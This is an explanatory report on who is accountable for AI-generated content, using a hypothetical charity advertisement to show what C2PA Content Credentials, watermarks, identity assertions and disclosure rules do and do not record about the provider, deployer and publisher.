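# Who Is Responsible for AI-Generated Content: What Content Credentials and Disclosure Laws Record

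## The parties behind a piece of AI-generated content

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a digital file that describe where it came from and how someone made or changed it. AI disclosure laws require companies to attach similar information to AI-generated images, audio, video or text, or to tell the audience that AI was involved. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Microsoft, lists rules that the European Union, California, China and South Korea have already passed. Even for an ordinary advertisement, the party that produced a file can be different from the party responsible for publishing it.

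### One advertisement, four parties

Suppose a charity wants to raise money after a flood and hires an advertising agency. A designer at the agency types a description into an image generator sold by an AI company, gets back a few dozen pictures and picks the most affecting one. It looks like a press photograph of a mother and two children on the roof of a house, with brown water up to the gutters. The agency adds the charity's logo and the line "They are still waiting". The charity's head of fundraising approves the proof by email, and the agency buys space on a social platform, which shows the advertisement to a few hundred thousand people. Some of them donate because they mistake the picture for a photograph of a real family.

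The AI company is the *provider* because it put the generator on the market under its own name. The agency is the *deployer* because it used the generator under its own authority. The charity is the *publisher* because it decided to release the advertisement to the public in its own name. The *platform* only carries the advertisement. EU law makes roughly these distinctions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an advertisement but lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only passes on other people's content.

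The roles depend on what each party did, so they can shift. If the charity's own staff had written the prompt, the charity would be both deployer and publisher. The term *accountable organization* applies across these roles. It means the organization that endorsed and published the content and that a donor, regulator or court can call on to answer for it. Here that appears to be the charity. If a fraudster had instead copied the logo and were collecting the donations himself, the charity would have endorsed nothing, even though its name would appear in the same place on the screen.

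It is easy to run together four questions about the flood picture:

1. Did someone use AI to make it? Yes, for the whole image.
2. Which tool made the file? The AI company's generator, in some particular version.
3. Who ordered and approved it? The charity ordered the advertisement, the designer chose the picture, and the head of fundraising approved the result.
4. Who answers if it misleads? The charity is the obvious candidate. A regulator might also pursue the agency, and the contract between the two may decide who pays in the end.

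Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. A charity in 1995 could have deceived its donors in the same way without AI, by hiring actors and a photographer, and the questions about approval and responsibility would have been the same. Conversely, a picture made with AI doesn't mislead anyone if its caption is honest.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that existing provenance standards address whether the claimed tool really produced an image, but not who is responsible for a harmful use. It proposes embedding information about the user in the generated content so that investigators can trace it after misuse. For the flood picture, such a trace would lead to the agency's account with the AI company, and perhaps to the designer's login. That would be useful, but it would not identify the charity.

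### How information stays with a file

*Metadata* is information about a file, stored alongside its content. A phone photograph usually holds the date and camera model, and often the location, in a format called Exif. Metadata about where a file came from and how it changed is *provenance metadata*. Ordinary provenance metadata is unsigned and unprotected, and as Young and colleagues note, people can easily edit it. The designer could add a camera model and a shutter speed to the flood picture in a minute or so. Metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and a platform that re-encodes uploads may drop the metadata unintentionally.

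A *watermark* is part of the content itself. It can be visible, such as a logo or a line of text over the picture, or invisible. To add an invisible watermark, an encoder changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder reads the pattern back, even after some alteration. An invisible watermark can hold only a little information, often just a reference number, so it works best alongside signed metadata. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), signed metadata is precise but liable to be lost, while a sparse watermark can survive long enough to lead back to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

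According to Young and colleagues, novices can remove visible watermarks, and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. Attackers can also forge watermarks to make an authentic photograph look synthetic. Text is even harder to watermark reliably, because paraphrasing defeats the watermark and detection is less accurate on short passages.

### Signatures and certificates

Signing deals with the editing problem, though not with the problem of loss. It starts from a *hash*, a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, asks two things of such a function. Nobody should be able, with any feasible amount of computing, to find an input that gives a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. Change one pixel of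 the flood picture and the hash comes out completely different. (There are also "soft" hashes, or fingerprints, which stay the same under small edits. They are good for finding copies of a picture and no good for showing that nobody has altered it.)

A *digital signature* adds a pair of keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical relation between them. The owner keeps the private key secret and can publish the public one. Write $m$ for the file and $H$ for the hash function. To sign, the owner's software computes the hash and combines it with the private key:

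$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(m))$$

The signature $s$ travels with the file. Whoever receives a file $m'$ computes its hash afresh and runs

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, H(m'),\, s)$$

In practice this succeeds only if $m'$ is identical to $m$, bit for bit, and $s$ came from the matching private key.

The arithmetic behind a digital signature does not identify the signer. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A *certificate* links a key to its owner. It is a small file containing the public key and the owner's identity. A *certificate authority*, which is a third party, checks who the owner is and signs the file. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a primer from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compares certificates to driver's licences.

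A certificate, like a licence, is only as trustworthy as the authority that issues it. Checking software therefore relies on a *trust list* of the certificates or authorities it will accept, and whoever maintains the list has a lot of influence over which signatures count. If a key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if the software checks for revocations.

### What a valid signature leaves open

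A valid signature with a good certificate shows only that whoever or whatever held a particular key signed particular bytes, and that those bytes have not changed since.

The signature covers only the data that went into the hash. The charity's slogan, the caption and the text of the post may all lie outside the signed image, and the deception may be in them. A generated flood scene above the words "Maria and her children, Tuesday morning" deceives in a way that the picture alone does not. Even within a single file, the signature may cover only part of the data. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The checking tool displayed the false location without flagging the change, because the phone had left that part of the file out of the hash.

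A signed picture can still be fake. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he had found a flaw in the camera's new signing feature. Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate the certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues show that after the revocation, one checking tool still reported the pug's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither tool indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

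This was a bug, but a camera working correctly would also sign a photograph of actors on a film-set roof. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer for the standard that a check can show that provenance information is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a signer on a known trust list, but not whether the information is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

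The word "signature" can be misleading about endorsement. When the head of fundraising signs a letter by hand, her signature identifies her and commits her to what the letter says. A digital signature identifies the signer, but whether it commits anyone depends on who holds the key and what they meant by using it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines the signer only as the holder of the private key.

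Suppose the generator automatically signs every picture with the AI company's key. Nobody at the company has looked at the flood picture or vouched for the appeal, and nobody at the charity has signed it. If the charity disowned the advertisement the next morning, the signature would still verify.

Signatures can still support accountability. One purpose of a signature under NIST's standard is to let a recipient show a third party that the claimed signatory did sign, which makes signing hard to deny later. If the charity signed the finished advertisement with its own key, and a certificate authority had confirmed that the key belonged to the charity, a donor would have fairly good evidence that the charity endorsed it. Young and colleagues make trust in the content depend on how far the viewer trusts the signer. That is reasonable, but it means the viewer first needs to find out whose key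 signed the file.

### Markings and labels

Disclosure laws distinguish between markings and labels. A *marking* is a machine-readable signal that the provider adds to the file to show that the content is AI-generated. For the European Commission, "machine-readable" means that software can easily find and extract the signal without human help. A *label* is a notice that the deployer or platform adds for people to see or hear. In the flood advertisement, the marking might be an invisible watermark that the generator puts into every picture it makes. The label might be the words "Image created with AI" in small type under the logo, which a donor can read while scrolling past.

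The marking and the label can each exist without the other. If the agency leaves the marking in place but prints no label, most viewers won't learn that AI was used. A label may also rest only on the uploader's declaration. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a study of EU labelling rules, describes the upload toggles and disclosure fields through which platforms may ask uploaders to declare their use of AI. Here the uploader is whoever at the agency books the advertising space. If that person forgets or chooses not to tick the box, the label appears only if the platform's own software detects the marking.

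The words "made with AI" on a picture indicate that someone used AI, but not who ordered the picture or who approved it. A marking or label could also include an organization's name, but which organization, and on whose authority, depends on the technical scheme and the statute.

### Which records name the accountable organization

Suppose a donor gives £50 in response to an advertisement about a family that does not exist. The records relevant to her case include the metadata, the watermark, any label, the logo, the platform's file on the advertising account, and the agency's invoice. Which of these name the organization that endorsed and published the advertisement, and who vouched for that name? The second question matters because a fraudster can type a charity's name as easily as the charity can.

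A record that names the accountable organization may help after an advertisement has misled someone. A donor who cannot tell who published an appeal has nobody to complain to, and an impostor should find it hard to obtain a certificate in the charity's name. But the record may add very little if the charity's name is on the advertisement anyway, or if investigators can reach the publisher through payment and account records that viewers never see. We can settle whether it matters by looking at actual cases and checking, in each one, whose name appeared, who was using that name, and who was ultimately held responsible.

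## C2PA credentials issued by an image generator

When the AI company's software makes the flood picture, it attaches a Content Credential to the file, which is the picture's first record. Such records are now very common. Hanna (2026), in *Introducing Credentio*, reports that nearly 40 Google products conform to the C2PA standard, and that the code behind them has scaled to tens of billions of images, videos, audio files and documents.

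### The fields of a manifest

A manifest, to give the Content Credential its technical name, has three layers. The assertions each make one statement about the file. The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and the claim signature covers the claim. One assertion, the *hard binding*, holds a hash of the image data. A single signature can therefore protect the whole structure. Changing a pixel breaks the hash in the hard binding, changing an assertion breaks its hash in the claim, and changing the claim breaks the signature. (The exception is any data that the signer left out of the hash, like the GPS location in the Pixel photograph.)

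C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide based on version 2.4 of the standard, gives the minimum that a generator should record about a new image. With the other usual fields added, the manifest of the flood picture would look roughly like this:

| Field | What it holds | Whom it names |
|---|---|---|
| Claim generator information | The software that assembled the manifest | The AI company's product |
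| "Created" action | The fact that the file is new, and the time of creation | Nobody |
| Software agent | The tool that made the picture, with its version | The AI company's product |
| Digital source type | A code for media made by a trained model | Nobody |
| Hard binding | A hash of the image data | Nobody |
| Trusted timestamp (optional) | A date signed by an outside service | The timestamping service |
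| Signing certificate | The signer's public key and identity | The AI company |

Neither the charity nor the agency is in the right-hand column.

The product names can be uninformative. Google's documentation gives "Google Media Processing Services" as the app or device for about twenty versions of its image, video and music models. Generators can also omit fields. A master's student reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Questions Regarding OpenAI's Implementation of the C2PA Standard for Generative AI Images*, that ChatGPT's images all lacked claim generator information, a field that had been mandatory since version 1.1.

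The digital source type comes from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. The value for the flood picture is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", meaning a model made the whole image without using existing media as its main input. If the designer had started from a real photograph of a flooded street and asked the generator to add the family, the right value would be "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". The codes describe how someone made the picture, so they would be the same for an honest illustration and a fraudulent appeal.

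The table lists two kinds of time. The generator writes the creation time itself, so a viewer has to trust the AI company for its accuracy. A trusted timestamp comes from a separate timestamping authority, which signs the date with its own key. The timestamp's main use is to let checking software determine whether the signer's certificate was valid on the day of signing, even if it has since expired.

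The certificate matters most for accountability, because a certificate authority has checked the name in it. On Google's images that name is Google LLC. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for the company's checking service, includes a sample result for an image. The service rates the manifest "trusted" and lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image" and the time of generation as 18:34:12 UTC on 27 July 2026. If this were the flood picture, the donor would know which company's system made it and when, to the second, but not who was asking her for money. OpenAI tells users of the service not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result. It also says on its help page that a positive result does not confirm that a picture is accurate or that its context is right.

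A generator can record more than the minimum. An optional AI disclosure assertion holds details of the model and a "human oversight level", for which C2PA's guide gives the example "prompt_guided". The donor could learn from this that somebody had typed a prompt. The generator can also store the prompt, any reference images and the random seed as *ingredients* of the picture. If the designer had typed the charity's name into a stored prompt, the name would be in the manifest, but the manifest would not identify who typed it. The guide warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises makers to get the prompt author's consent before including them. It also allows custom fields, such as an asset number. If the AI company kept logs, an investigator could presumably use such a number to find the agency's account.

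Even a generator that recorded all the information it had would not have the publisher's name, because it seals the manifest before anyone has decided to publish the picture. The charity will have to answer for that decision, but when the manifest is sealed, the designer has a few dozen candidate pictures and the head of fundraising hasn't seen any of them. The agency could still use the picture for a different client or throw it away.

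### Adding the logo

The donor sees a finished advertisement, with a logo and a line of text that the generator did not produce. If the designer adds them in software that supports C2PA, the software writes a second manifest, which begins with an "opened" action instead of "created" and refers to the generated picture as its parent ingredient. A "placed" action can then record the logo and an "edited" action the text, with the source type "humanEdits". The software agent is now the editing program, and the signer is normally that program or its maker. The finished advertisement therefore carries the names of two software companies and an indication that a human did some of the work.

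Checking software can compare the finished advertisement with the hash in the second manifest. It usually can't repeat the check on the original picture, because the original file is no longer available. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing program validates the ingredient when someone adds it and stores the result. Viewers then rely on that result.

If the designer edits the image in a program that does not support C2PA, the original credential may disappear or stop validating. Google's documentation treats any such edit as tampering. But the designer can reopen the edited file in a program that does support C2PA and get a new signature. The explainer gives the example of a crop, and says the new signer "implicitly attests" to the unrecorded change. This makes sense for a newspaper that signs its own photographs, since an editor there can look at the crop and decide whether it is fair.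 It makes much less sense for a program that signs whatever its customer opens, because the program's maker never saw the change and has no opinion about it.

Editing can also hide which company's AI made an image. OpenAI's service reports a Content Credential as "detected" only if a valid manifest names OpenAI as its issuer and includes an AI-generation action. It reports "not detected" for a manifest from a third party. An advertisement that the designer finished in another company's software might therefore fail this part of the check, even though OpenAI's model made the picture.

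### From actors to machines

The first version of the C2PA standard, 1.0, had more room for people and organizations. It based trust on the identity of the "actor" associated with the signing key. An actor could be a camera, a program or a cloud service, the person using one of these, or an organization, so the charity itself could have been the signer. People who helped make the assertions could add their own digital credentials as further evidence for the viewer to weigh. However, the identity behind a key could be pseudonymous or completely anonymous. In the specification's example, a photographer takes a picture and the camera builds the manifest.

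Since version 2.0, C2PA has concentrated on "machine" identity, according to its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*. The machine is typically an application, service or hardware product that generates or modifies content. The trust model in version 2.3 is based on the identity of the "signer", where version 1.0 had "actor". The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) writes extensions to C2PA for naming people and organizations. Its *Identity Assertion* draft of April 2024 describes the signature as one issued by the vendor whose software or hardware made the claim.

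The term "machine identity" is slightly odd, because machines don't hold legal responsibility and the certificates viewers see name companies, such as Google LLC. In practice, the change means that a generated picture carries the provider's name.

C2PA gives privacy as its reason for leaving human and organizational identity out of the core standard. In one example from its explainer, a human rights defender films police violence at a protest, and a human rights organization removes the defender's details from the file before the footage goes to court. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that some users of the standard want creators' names attached to their work at all times, to protect their rights in it, while other creators do not want anyone to identify them. Google has gone further than the core standard. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe a certificate system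 for the Pixel 10 phone that prevents anyone from linking a photograph to the person who took it, or even to other photographs from the same phone.

This argument is strong when applied to a witness with a phone, but much weaker for a charity that asks the public for money under its own name. C2PA does not really claim otherwise. In its recommendation, C2PA accepts that a claim generator often acts for a person or organization, whose identity can be critically important to consumers, particularly in news. It leaves that identity to the identity assertion, an extension from CAWG.

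The C2PA standard now distinguishes *created* assertions, which originate with the claim signer, from *gathered* assertions, which come from elsewhere and which the standard explicitly does not attribute to the signer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, gives "This image was generated using Adobe Firefly" as an example of a created assertion. The hard binding is also always a created assertion.

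The AI company can vouch for the model name and the hash because its own software runs the model and can compute the hash. If the company also let the designer type "Commissioned by" and the name of the charity, it would have no way to check the name, so the name would belong among the gathered assertions. The signature would still cover the words, and changing them later would invalidate it, but this would be equally true if the designer had entered a false name. A viewer who has never heard of gathered assertions could easily assume that someone had verified the name.

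### What the trust list certifies

A signature from an AI company is useful only if checking software accepts the company's certificate. In the early years, C2PA's own checking site relied on an Interim Trust List, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. C2PA now directs companies to the official C2PA Trust List, part of a wider conformance program that covers generator products, the validators that check files, and the authorities that issue certificates. Conforming products go on a public list. OpenAI joined the list of generators in 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

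To conform, a generator has to follow the C2PA specification and meet a set of security requirements. C2PA also assigns assurance levels, and Google's Pixel Camera app reached Level 2, the highest that existed when Lynch and Hanna wrote. The requirements and levels cover how well a company has built its product, not whether its customers are honest. The charity's agency and a fraudster with a copied logo could each generate a flood picture, and both pictures would count as "trusted".

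Sources disagree about how much conformance shows even about the product. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the program ensures that implementations behave consistently and predictably. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on companies' self-reports and includes no examination of source code or of how the product works. The contradictory verdicts on Nikon's signed pug image both came from conforming validators, which is fairly direct evidence against consistency.

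Nikon revoked the certificate behind that picture in November 2025. That was a sensible response to a faulty camera, but it does nothing about a person who publishes a fake picture as news, because the certificate identified only the camera. Out of concern for privacy, C2PA also makes checking for revocation optional and allows it only through an online query, forbidding downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues think online queries are worse for privacy than downloaded lists. A query can reveal which certificate somebody is checking, whereas a validator with a downloaded list doesn't need to send one.

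The problem extends beyond Nikon. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture with a valid credential labelling it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app.

### What reaches the donor

A manifest is as easy to lose as other metadata. The flood advertisement's manifest could be lost when the designer exports the file, when the agency uploads it, or when the platform makes smaller copies for different screens. OpenAI's announcement lists format changes, uploads and resizing among the causes of loss. In their comparison of methods, Young and colleagues count watermarks, but not signed metadata, as resistant to removal by platforms.

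OpenAI has therefore added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images. In the documentation's example of a successful SynthID detection, the model and generation time fields are empty. A donor who took a screenshot of the advertisement might still learn that the picture came from OpenAI. If the check found nothing, she could conclude very little, since the picture might have lost its signals or come from another company's model.

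Young and colleagues recommend using the watermark to retrieve a stored copy of the manifest. This would restore the details that the platform had dropped. The manifest would name the AI company as the signer and would not mention any charity.

Someone also has to show the information to viewers. OpenAI's public tool requires people to save the picture and upload it to a website, which few will do for an advertisement they see while scrolling. Young and colleagues want platforms to display validated C2PA information by default and let users download the full manifest. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show some provenance data. C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee, but joining does not in itself mean that TikTok shows credentials to viewers.

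If displayed credentials had shown the donor that a model generated the whole picture, she might have guessed that the family did not exist and kept her £50. But if she wanted the money back after donating, even a perfectly preserved manifest would identify only the AI company, and she would have to identify the charity from the logo.

### Two assessments from 2026

The study by Golaszewski and colleagues is the harsher of the two main assessments of C2PA published in 2026. The team, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used formal methods, which means modelling the protocol mathematically and testing whether its security properties hold. By their account C2PA makes two security claims. Validators should detect tampering with a credential, and they should detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team adds three goals that it considers essential:

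- The generator and the validator should agree on the timestamp.
- Validators using the same version and trust lists should agree with each other.
- Validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 achieve none of the five.

The signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators will display the new date with no warning that it may not be the original. In the flood appeal, if a regulator suspected that the charity had prepared its "photograph" before the flood, the date in the credential would be poor evidence for or against that suspicion.

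Credentials can also stop validating as they age. Under version 1.0 of the standard, manifests were to remain verifiable indefinitely, even after a certificate had expired, and version 2.3 has a similar provision for signatures with trusted timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US rules require some records of political advertising to be kept for two years, so a credential could stop validating before that period ends.

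Some of these criticisms are based on a standard that C2PA did not set for itself. The coalition lets signers exclude data from the hash so that people can later remove a location for their own safety, and requiring the hash to cover the whole file would interfere with this. The team proposes handling such removals with additional signatures. The findings on revocation and contradictory validators are harder to excuse because they undermine the two claims C2PA makes. The team advises against relying on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until C2PA has fixed it.

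According to Golaszewski and colleagues, some of their suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, and in the Pixel 10 Pro, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA and its critics disagree less than they seem to on the more general complaint that people read too much into credentials. C2PA already concedes in its explainer that credentials are no cure-all for misinformation and that anyone can remove the metadata. The critics object to promotional material that gives a stronger impression of what credentials can do.

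Young and colleagues write from inside the coalition, since Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and they are more hopeful. But they worry about what they call a *reversal attack*, in which someone makes authentic content look synthetic, or synthetic content look authentic. Suppose a news agency has a real photograph of a family on a roof, and someone who wants to discredit it uses an AI tool to retouch a corner of the sky. The new manifest correctly records the use of AI, a platform puts an AI label on the picture, and people conclude that there was no family. Better cryptography would not fix this, because every signature is already valid.

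Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites clear up this kind of confusion by showing where in the picture the edits are, so that a viewer could see that the AI had changed only the sky. C2PA's guide already provides for this, with coordinates for the region that a tool has changed. Young and colleagues would also show the public only results that deserve high confidence, and keep the weaker signals for forensic investigators.

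They think high confidence is possible where a generator signs in a secure environment and links the manifest to a watermark. They rule it out for conventional cameras that work offline, because their owners have physical access to the hardware. An image generator on a company's own servers is much easier to secure, because the company can keep the signing key on its premises. A Content Credential may therefore be relatively reliable when it records that a particular AI company's system made the flood picture, at least once validators check for revoked certificates.

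The two groups' proposed repairs would make that statement even more reliable, but the generator's manifest would still omit the charity. Young and colleagues see value in identity information when an organization deliberately includes it. The charity would have to do this itself, with a credential in its own name.

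## Identity assertions and publisher certificates

To put its own name in the flood advertisement's credential, a charity can sign the whole manifest, as the AI company did for the generated picture. Alternatively, a software product can sign the manifest, and the charity can add an *identity assertion*, a separate statement inside the manifest that it signs with its own key. News publishers at first signed whole manifests, but C2PA and the news industry's standards body now recommend the identity assertion, mainly because C2PA has reserved the manifest signature for products.

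### A signature inside a signature

The identity assertion, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), avoids the problem of the unchecked "Commissioned by" line. A signature from the charity's own key is the evidence for the name, so the software's maker doesn't need to check it.

CAWG calls the person or organization that the assertion describes the *named actor*, and whoever controls the key the *credential holder*. Here the charity is both. Suppose the designer has finished the advertisement in a program that supports identity assertions, and the head of fundraising has approved it. The signing then goes roughly like this:

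1. The program writes the usual assertions: the hard binding, the list of actions and perhaps some metadata, such as a caption.
2. The program draws up a *signer payload*, which lists the assertions that the charity is going to sign for, with a hash of each. The payload can also state the charity's role, which here would be publisher.
3. The charity signs the payload with its private key.
4. The program stores the payload and the charity's signature together as the identity assertion.
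5. The program lists all the assertions in the claim, including the identity assertion, and signs the claim with its own key.

Write $b$ for the hard binding, $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ for the other assertions in the payload and $r$ for the role. The charity's part is

$$p = (H(b), H(a_1), \ldots, H(a_n), r), \qquad s_{\text{charity}} = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{charity}},\, H(p))$$

and the program's part is

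$$s_{\text{program}} = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{program}},\, H(c))$$

where the claim $c$ contains a hash of the identity assertion $(p, s_{\text{charity}})$ as well as hashes of the other assertions. Because the payload includes the hard binding, a fraudster can't cut the charity's signature out of this advertisement and paste it into another one, as he could with the logo.

The charity's signature covers only what is in the payload. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, has a sample payload that refers only to the hard binding, although the manifest also records an action. A charity that signed like this would tie its name to the picture but not to the statement that a trained model generated it, which would still come from the software alone. To sign that statement too, the charity would have to refer to the actions assertion in the payload.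 Few donors would notice the difference, but a charity accused of hiding its use of AI would be better off if it had signed the disclosure itself.

A manifest can hold any number of identity assertions, and one can refer to another. The designer could sign for the edits, and the charity could then sign for the whole advertisement, including the designer's identity assertion. CAWG suggests this nesting as a way for an organization to endorse an individual's credential. In another CAWG example, similar to the flood appeal, an advertising agency finds fraudsters offering a sneaker brand's shoes at fake discounts, so it starts using identity assertions in its campaign. Before the campaign goes live, the agency removes the designer's name and leaves the brand's, because customers need to know that the offer comes from the brand but don't need to know who designed the advertisement.

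When a donor's software checks the finished file, it first validates the manifest, including the program's signature and certificate. It then recomputes the hashes in the payload and verifies the charity's signature with the public key in the charity's certificate. To determine whether that certificate can be trusted, the software needs a separate trust list for identities, because the C2PA Trust List covers products.

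The two results are independent, which could easily confuse people. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's software library, one kind of identity assertion can fail its trust check while the manifest stays "Trusted" based on the program's certificate. The library reports the doubtful identity only as an informational note. This is reasonable for developers, who can read the note, but if an app showed donors the word "Trusted" next to a charity's unverified name, they could mistake a fraudster for the charity.

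### What "endorse" commits the signer to

According to CAWG's draft of October 2024, people should generally read the charity's signature as showing its "authorization of or active participation in" the production of the file. Either is enough, so the charity could sign because it authorized the advertisement, even though it made none of it, and the designer could sign for making it, despite having no authority to publish it. A viewer could tell them apart only by their roles.

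Nobody checks the roles that named actors claim. Yakoa (2025), in a proposal for extending the format, objects that these actors certify their own role and involvement, so the resulting statement deserves only limited trust. The objection is fair when an illustrator wants credit for a drawing. It is weaker when a charity declares itself the publisher of an appeal, because the charity is taking on responsibility and has little to gain by lying. An impostor could make the same declaration but could not sign it with the charity's key.

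Other organizations read more into the signature than CAWG does. SSL.com, a certificate authority, advertises on its page *Cryptographically prove your content is real, and that it came from you* that its CAWG certificate proves the named entity "created or endorses the content". In its published answers to publishers' questions, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026) treats a publisher's identity assertion as a statement that the publisher stands by the content and the process that led to publication.

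A publisher may well mean this when it signs, but CAWG's definition doesn't require it to. The charity could admit that it authorized a flood advertisement and still say that it trusted the agency to find a real photograph. A regulator or court would have to decide how much weight to give that excuse. The signature would at least make it hard for the charity to deny any connection with the advertisement. CAWG intends this effect and describes the link between the named actor and the signed assertions as "non-repudiable".

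CAWG states explicitly that the signature does not indicate ownership of the content. It also does not show that the content is true. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) hosts CAWG, and in its *Building AI Trust at Scale*, CAWG co-chair Eric Scouten complains that people mistake the group for a fact-checking service like Snopes or PolitiFact.

CAWG also defines an *endorsement assertion*, which records permission to write a new manifest and, despite its name, does not indicate approval of the content. Suppose a newspaper signs a photograph, and a content delivery network, a company that distributes files for websites, converts it to another format. The network has to write a new manifest for the converted file, and it can show that it had permission by including an endorsement that the newspaper signed in advance. The endorsement identifies the network's certificate by its hash and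 states when the permission starts and ends.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's draft *Endorsement Assertion* (2024) limits the permission to publishing, transcoding (converting to another format) and repackaging. If the new manifest records any other action, such as a crop, the endorsement fails validation. The permission applies to whatever the newspaper signs during the period, a year in the draft's example, and isn't tied to a particular file, so it can't show that anyone at the newspaper looked at a given picture.

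The endorsement must also come from whoever signed the earlier manifest, and the signer is now normally a product. If the charity had finished its advertisement in another company's software, it seems that company would have to issue the endorsement, even if the charity had put its own name in an identity assertion.

### Proving that the name is real

Identity assertions can carry different kinds of evidence that a key really belongs to the charity:

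| Evidence | What someone has checked | Who signs the payload |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | That the organization exists and that the applicant acts for it, if the certificate authority is strict | The organization |
| Identity claims aggregator | That a person controls certain accounts or websites, holds an identity document or belongs to an organization | The aggregator |
| Verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (still under discussion at CAWG) | That the organization is a registered legal entity and that certain people may act for it | The organization, possibly through several people |

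For organizations, C2PA recommends CAWG's Organizational Identity Profile, which builds on X.509, the standard certificate format. C2PA also uses X.509 for products. According to IPTC, the profile requires organizations to use the identity assertion, sign it with an X.509 certificate and support CAWG's metadata assertion. The metadata assertion holds information such as captions, dates, usage rights and a declaration that the publisher used AI. The charity could attach the words "Illustration made with AI; this is not a real family" and sign them together with the picture. If the donor saw those words, she would learn more of what she wanted to know than she could from the generator's manifest.

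A certificate authority's policy determines what it checks. IPTC accepts authorities for its own program only if they confirm that the organization is real and registered in a supported jurisdiction, and that the person requesting the certificate acts on its behalf. IPTC says an identity certificate costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year. The charity would also need a signed manifest to hold its identity assertion. SSL.com says on its product page *CAWG Certificates* that customers will need a C2PA certificate to sign the manifest, though a publisher that uses someone else's signing software can rely on that software's certificate.

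At first CAWG didn't define which identity certificates a validator should accept. Paquin, in *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal*, suggested letting the owner of a web address sign, so that viewers could see which website a file came from and judge for themselves. CAWG's leaders instead chose an interim trust model for version 1.2 of the identity assertion, which Perry and Scouten (2025) announced in *C2PA & CAWG*. It is based largely on the certificates that companies already use to sign email, which is practical because a market in them already exists.

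Aggregators are mainly for individuals. An illustrator may have an Instagram account and a driver's licence, but she can't sign a file with either. If she proves to an aggregator that the account is hers, it can issue a credential for each file and sign it on her behalf. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* gives an example credential from Adobe's aggregator, which lists a person's Instagram, Behance, LinkedIn and Twitter accounts and the date Adobe checked each one. The credential dates from April 2025, six months after Adobe checked the accounts in October 2024.

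This would be weak evidence for the charity. It might show that whoever published the advertisement controlled the charity's website or social media account, but a hacker could control them too. Its value also depends on the aggregator. The Content Authenticity Initiative warns that anyone can create an identifier, act as their own aggregator and assert any identity they like. The list of trusted aggregators in its library is therefore empty until an app's developer adds one.

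The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) is a signed digital credential based on the Legal Entity Identifier, a registered 20-character code for a single legal entity, used mostly in finance. Hardman (2024), in *Why X509 Certs Should Be Secondary Evidence of Org Identity*, argues that organizations should rely mainly on vLEIs or something similar and use certificates only as support. An organization lasts for decades while its certificates keep expiring, and at each renewal outsiders have only the certificate authority's word that the new holder is the same as the old one. A certificate also depends on one secret key. Hardman would prefer a system in which an organization could require several people to sign when the stakes are high, for instance three of seven board members. Organizations would also commit in advance to their next key and store it elsewhere, so that someone who stole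 the current key could not take permanent control.

The point about the single key matters most for the flood appeal. If one employee can use the charity's key, the signature shows only that this employee, or a server the employee set up, signed the file. The head of fundraising may never have seen it. Hardman's point about expiry matters less here. The 47-day limit Hardman cites, due by 2029, applies to website certificates. C2PA's trusted timestamps, though flawed, are also meant to deal with expired certificates.

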